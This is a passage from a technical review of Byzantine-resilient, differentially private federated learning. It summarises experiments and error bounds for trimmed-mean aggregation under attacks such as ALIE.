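They tested this in more than 2,000 runs with 15 workers and a network of 79,510 parameters. In the more demanding settings, matching the accuracy of private training without attackers took batches of at least 1,000 instead of about 50. With 6 Byzantine workers using ALIE and the strongest privacy setting, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with 84% to 85% without privacy noise or attackers. A note added to the paper directs readers to a 2023 analysis by Allouah and colleagues that uses a more general definition of resilience.

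A trusted server makes the problem easier. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the server adds the privacy noise after computing a trimmed mean. The method protects a client's whole dataset instead of a single example. The server also mixes each client's vector with the previous noisy update. This limits how much one client can change the result, so privacy requires less noise.

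This removes the main complication for the random gradient test, because the trimmed mean receives honest vectors without privacy noise and random vectors stand out as they normally would. The mixing step shifts and shrinks all the vectors equally, so $\sigma/s$ is unchanged. However, the clients send momentum, so $s$ should be the spread of their momentum vectors.

Xiang and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, their method's lasting error is close to the theoretical minimum. They compare the method with an earlier one by Allouah and colleagues that doesn't require clients to trust the server. Leaving constants aside, Byzantine clients multiply the main privacy error by $1 + f/n$ in the new bound and $1 + f$ in the earlier one, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. With 250 of 1,000 clients Byzantine, the factors are 1.25 and 251. Part of this improvement depends on clients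 trusting the server, so it isn't available to those who want to keep their data private from the server.

Experiments with those numbers of clients used the ALIE, bit flipping, mimic and IPM attacks, and the trimmed mean was the most accurate of the robust methods under privacy noise. None of these three privacy studies includes random gradients among its main attacks, so the predictions above about matched noise still need to be tested.
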